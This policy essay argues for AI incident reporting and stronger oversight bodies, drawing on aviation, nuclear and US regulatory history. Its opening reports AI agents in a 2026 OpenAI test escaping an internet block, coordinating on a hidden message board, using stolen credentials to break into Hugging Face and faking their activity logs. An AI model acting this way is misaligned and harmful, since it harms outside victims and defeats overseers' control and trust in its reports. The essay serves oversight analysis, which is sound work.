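In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and access to the open internet blocked. The agents got past the block and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. About 1,200 of them had found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

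The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The information about the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet, both against OpenAI's restrictions | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
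| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing | Security leaders, who didn't grasp the significance of the messages |
| 10–13 July | Agents use stolen credentials and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own models | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
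| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By 24 July, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and let METR and Redwood Research study how the models had behaved. Mission Local reports that the two non-profits could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report explains much more about the agents than about the company. Before the report came out, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

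On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under the state's reporting law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody was hurt and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this test measured hacking. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the state would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A reporting duty that takes this much legal analysis to apply will miss most warnings.

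OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

By then the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating, and in November he sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

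These are allegations, and they don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's July updates. OpenAI (2026) said it had found no other activity as severe, and most of the 80 escapes may have been minor. But a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to disclose as little as possible. California's first investigator with legal powers was also its prosecutor, so it was likely to get guarded answers.

### What a standing system would have changed

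American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain events, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely. An AI law could similarly list events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. Examples include a model reaching a network its developer had closed to it, using credentials nobody gave it, or altering its own logs.

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its team saw in late May. With California's 15-day deadline, the report would have arrived by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI had missed that sign and reported only the alert of 27 June, California's deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A shorter deadline would partly make up for missing the first sign, since Europe's five days would have ended on 2 July, about a week before the attack.

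The report alone might not have stopped anything. On-call staff looked at the June alert and decided that the test could go on, and a state official reading four short items might well have agreed. The benefit would have come from connecting the events. The people handling the July outage didn't understand what another team had seen in May, and a formal report would have made that harder to overlook.

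A central office could also have asked every large developer on 16 July whether the unknown agents at Hugging Face were theirs. OpenAI made the connection four days later, and only after a separate alert in its own systems.

Other developers would have benefited from an early warning too. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own incident in its *Incident Report*. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

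The institute deserves credit for publishing this. But the case shows that an organisation testing models can cause an incident, so the investigator shouldn't be part of a testing institute.

*OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation* (Arnold and Llerena) calls for an agency able to investigate AI incidents fully. The agency could be fairly small if it borrowed specialists from METR, Redwood and the developers, as the NTSB borrows engineers from manufacturers. Legislators would need to give it the power to demand records and to choose its own dates and questions. With those powers, an investigator could have started in May and examined OpenAI's decisions as well as its models.

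### How much the public should see

Confidentiality brings in more reports. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers had to report their errors but could do so in confidence and without punishment. They filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Some of the increase came from making reporting compulsory, but controllers had clearly been withholding many reports out of fear.

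NASA conceals who made a mistake but publishes the hazard, which is what makes its confidential reporting useful. California has copied the confidentiality but not the publication. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records laws, and the state gives the governor and legislature an anonymised summary once a year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Other developers could therefore wait many months to learn about a weakness they share. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

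Anonymity also works less well for companies than for pilots. There are so few frontier developers that an account of an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test would point to two or three of them. An individual engineer is easier to protect, so a neutral body, perhaps a non-profit with a legal duty of confidentiality, should take reports from employees as well as companies.

The public has a stronger claim to know about an incident once it affects an outsider. Hugging Face was entitled to know immediately whose agents were in its systems, and its users had good reason to ask whether their data was safe. California already requires companies to tell people when hackers take their personal information. A developer whose model breaks into someone else's computers should have to tell the victim at once and publicly identify itself within days. It can withhold details that would help an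 attacker until the flaw is fixed, up to a deadline like CERT's.

For near misses inside a company, the collecting body could keep the company's name confidential and publish the lesson within a month. The regulator would waive penalties only for developers that reported on time. Under a ten-day limit, like the one for pilots, OpenAI would have had until about 10 June to report what its team saw in late May.

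## Checking that the institution still keeps up

Incident reports are evidence about the overseer as well as the developers. If a regulator hears about models escaping from tests for two years and still has no test for escapes, it has fallen behind, even if every report arrived on time. Someone judging an oversight body a few years after its founding should look for four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Early signs |
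|---|---|---|
| Outdated methods | Tests no longer separate dangerous models from safer ones | Every new model scores near the top; incidents occur that no test covered |
| Lost expertise | Staff can't judge the evidence that companies send them | Specialists leave; staff accept summaries they used to check |
| Capture | The body serves the companies it oversees | Findings soften between draft and publication; staff stop asking for access |
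| Political control | Politicians decide what the body finds or publishes | Unexplained dismissals, withheld reports, new reporting lines |

### Tests that wear out

In August 2024 researchers at Stanford published Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The best model at the time solved 17.5% of them without hints. Eighteen months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model solved nearly all the tasks it was given when allowed thirty attempts at each.

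A low score on a test like this is reassuring, but a top score doesn't show how much more the model can do beyond the hardest task in the set. The range of difficulty therefore limits how long a test stays useful. If the tasks take a skilled person between one and sixteen hours, the range covers four doublings, and at METR's current rate models would go from failing most of the test to passing most of it in about 14 months.

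Tests also become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores barely dropped. An overseer can run the same check with little extra work by replacing a tenth of its questions every few months and comparing scores on the old and new questions.

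Britain's AI Security Institute has kept its cyber tests useful for longer by grading tasks from novice to expert, so that the harder tasks are still informative as the easier ones become less so. In December 2025 it reported that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

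Harder questions don't help if the overseer is testing for the wrong thing. A reviewer should list the past year's serious incidents and ask which of the overseer's tests could have given warning of each one. For the Hugging Face break-in, the reviewer would ask whether any test had covered large groups of agents sharing messages.

Evaluators disagree about how to find such gaps. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so an overseer should still be sampling to find what models already do and running deliberate experiments, the only way to find what they might do next.

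### How Britain hires specialists

Test design depends on a few people whom AI companies also want to hire. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the British institute's forerunner in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. He recruited people who had worked at the leading developers, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who became chief scientist.

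The institute pays specialists more than ordinary civil servants by adding a technical allowance to the standard salary. Its job adverts in 2025 offered packages from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level the allowance was about £76,000, more than the salary. Leading developers often advertise two or three times as much, not counting shares, so the institute also has to attract people with interesting work, early access to models and some influence on government.

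It does seem to have influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by its American counterpart. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.)

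The American centre also has capable people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But according to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much funding, even counting a loan that raises the American centre's money for the year to about $15 million.

The British arrangement could still fail, because the allowance is a pay policy that a future minister could cut. Losing a dozen senior people would hurt the institute far more than losing a dozen administrators, so a reviewer should look at who leaves, where they go and how long their posts stay empty.

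### What the aviation regulator stopped knowing

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

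The FAA has long let manufacturers do part of its certification work. Under the current programme, some of a company's engineers check designs on the agency's behalf, while the company still employs and manages them. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. The transportation department's inspector general found that the agency at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment of the MCAS flight-control software.

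Boeing changed MCAS while developing the aircraft. The early version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the group that decided on pilot training did not. That group agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements and the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

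An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In its final report in 2020, a House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report also described an internal Boeing survey from 2016, two years before the first crash, in which 39% of the engineers doing delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. Reviewers should look for early signs like this.

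Although some people blamed delegation, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the system was sound overall. The committee had a point, because accident rates had fallen for decades under delegation, and no agency could recheck every part of an airliner. But an agency can follow its procedures and still not know that the most important assumption has changed.

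In December 2020 Congress passed a law to restore some of the FAA's control. The agency must now approve each engineer a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and managers who pressure those engineers face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA can't delegate decisions on new, critical design features until it reviews the assumptions about how pilots will react.

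Problems with FAA oversight continued after the law passed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had left out four bolts, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. Congress had mostly tightened the checks on designs rather than on manufacturing.

An AI regulator that relies on private auditors could lose touch in the same way, for instance if nobody told it that a coding agent had gained a web browser since its audit. A reviewer could test how well the regulator can judge evidence by giving its staff a few past evaluation reports, some with a planted error, and asking which conclusions they would reject. Staff who miss the planted errors are unlikely to find real ones in new reports.

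### Recognising capture

Regulatory capture is hard to prove, and in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people diagnose it too readily. They define capture as regulation moving repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. An overseer that is understaffed but not captured might also produce weak reports, and it needs a different remedy.

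Close contact with those they oversee can make overseers more lenient without anyone intending it, as happened with bank supervisors in New York. Chiodo expects the same to happen to embedded auditors who enjoy a company's Friday drinks, and Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Such claims are hard to settle from outside, as the dispute over METR's ties to AI companies shows.

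A reviewer with access to the overseer's records could compare draft findings with published ones and note which changes followed a company's comments. Some of those changes will be legitimate corrections. But if nearly all make the company look better, and the evaluators can't point to new evidence, the reviewer should worry. The reviewer should also interview former staff, who have less to lose by speaking openly.

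In aviation, for example, many of the FAA's safety staff said in a survey made public in 2020 that senior managers cared too much about the industry's business goals. Their answers were enough to show a problem without proof of corruption.

### CAISSI and the White House

The US government's AI testing centre has shown several signs of political control. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute.

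| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| April 2026 | The White House removes its new director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| May 2026 | Commerce deletes a web page section about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft |
| June 2026 | Officials tell it to pause public reports on its model reviews |
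| July 2026 | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after about three months |
| By October 2026 | It becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

When the centre was first renamed, its purpose also changed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is unusual work for a testing laboratory. At the second renaming, the main change to the mission that NIST publishes was from "AI" to "SI", for super intelligence.

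A new name alone is weak evidence. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and the institute kept publishing. The dismissals and the pause in reporting are more worrying. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. If that is right, the White House chose the head of a technical body partly because of its own attitude to a company the body tests.

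The pause was meant to last while officials carried out the president's June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

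Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the dismissals and the pause by 1 September. Khanna added that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

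The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in August, guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But the individual models it has assessed publicly since 2025 are Chinese, so readers can't see whether it has found comparable problems in American ones.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

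According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

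There is a reasonable argument for the move. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision. Officials who work closer to the president may have more influence, and perhaps get more money. Leung's role in Britain suggests that this closeness can help.

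But the centre can advise a president without giving the president's staff control over what it finds or publishes. It could send a liaison to the White House while its director kept the right to publish. An informal reporting line is the worst arrangement, because it leaves no record of who told the centre to drop a finding.

### What American law now allows

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting presidents dismiss their heads only for specific reasons. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could lose their jobs only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. Courts then applied the decision broadly to other multimember boards whose work they regarded as partly legislative or judicial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of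 For-Cause Removal Protections*.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of the permitted reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). In dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of all but ignoring precedent.

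The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her case continues. The majority relied partly on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, and no AI regulator could point to a similar tradition.

The ruling doesn't directly cover lower-ranking officers or career civil servants, but Jones Day (2026) thinks it could be used to argue that the president can dismiss them too. A testing centre's researchers may therefore be easier to dismiss than they appear.

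CAISI's director never had this kind of protection, so the decision changed nothing for the centre. But it ruled out the obvious remedy, a federal AI commission whose members the president can't easily dismiss.

Congress can still protect the centre's work by writing its duties into law. It could require CAISSI to publish a summary of every assessment within 60 days, or to give two congressional committees written reasons for withholding it. A president could still dismiss the director, but suppressing a finding would leave a record. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June, would write some of the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A House spending rule prevented the bill's sponsors from proposing more.

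### A scorecard

Five numbers cover much of this check if someone outside the institution collects them the same way every year. In a hypothetical country, a reviewer compares the Model Safety Office's second year with its fifth.

| Measure | Year 2 | Year 5 | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from new evidence to a revised test | 41 | 118 | Much worse |
| Findings answered by the deadline | 51 of 60 (85%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | Better |
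| Access requests refused | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | Better |
| Share of income from the largest funder | 35% | 62% | Worse |
| Technical staff who left during the year | 6 of 50 (12%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | Slightly worse |

Of the eighty findings in year 5, twelve were severe, and companies answered only five of those on time. They replied promptly to nearly everything that was easy to fix. These details are more alarming than the overall results, from which the reviewer might conclude that the office is doing reasonably well, with some delay in its tests.

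The fall in refusals is also misleading. Companies granted 32 requests in year 2 and only 23 in year 5, because evaluators had stopped asking for things they expected companies to refuse. Seven of the nine people who left were on the fourteen-person team that designs tests. Losing half of that team would explain why revisions now take 118 days, which is longer than models' time horizons take to double at METR's current estimated rate.

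So the office's main problem is lost expertise, which has made its methods outdated. Its growing dependence on one funder is a separate risk. An average of the five measures would have hidden all this, so the reviewer should publish the raw counts and set warning levels in advance. Sensible levels for this office might be 90 days for revising a test and 80% of severe findings answered on time.

People will also learn to improve the numbers without improving the work. An office could raise its answer rate by reporting trivial findings, or cut its revision time by changing a few words in a test. Checking a random sample of cases behind each number makes this harder.

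Because none of the five measures would reveal political control, the reviewer should separately list every change in the office's leadership and every report that the office finished but didn't publish, with the reason it wasn't published.

### Overlap, outside reviews and closure dates

China and the EU made their passengers safer by not waiting for the FAA to ground the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. After the aircraft's first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet could have up to fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

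Overlap between overseers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two bodies each miss 30% of serious flaws independently, 9% will get past both. If they use similar tests, so that the second misses 80% of whatever the first misses, 24% will get past both. Two AI institutes that use the same tests therefore add less protection than they seem to.

Having two bodies also costs money and uses scarce specialists, and each may relax because it expects the other to catch problems. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure in this way. But if one organisation loses its funding, as the CVE catalogue nearly did, overlap keeps some of the work going.

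Scheduled outside reviews cost less. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to examine a country's nuclear regulator and usually publishes their reports. A team that visited Japan in 2007 said the law should make clearer that the regulator was independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had not hosted a follow-up visit by March 2011, when the Fukushima reactors melted down. The next year, it replaced the regulator with a more independent one.

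The visitors had noticed the right problem, but a government can easily ignore polite advice. An AI review should set a follow-up date when it begins, and the overseer should have to respond publicly to each recommendation. At least some reviewers should come from fields such as aviation or auditing, because AI evaluators may depend on one another for their next job.

The harshest check is a sunset clause for the whole organisation, which closes it on a set date unless it is renewed. Texas has used these clauses since 1977. Most of its agencies come up for renewal about every twelve years, and the state has abolished or merged dozens this way.

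But in 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, nearly expired because politicians held up its renewal in a fight over which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save it. A closure date also makes hiring harder, since a specialist with an offer from OpenAI is unlikely to join an office that might not exist in eighteen months.

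An AI overseer's closure date should apply only to the organisation, so that developers' duties continue. If legislators failed to renew the organisation in time, its powers, records and staff would pass to a named successor. A twelve-year cycle is too long for this field. Five years would give the body time to build a track record, with a shorter outside review halfway through.
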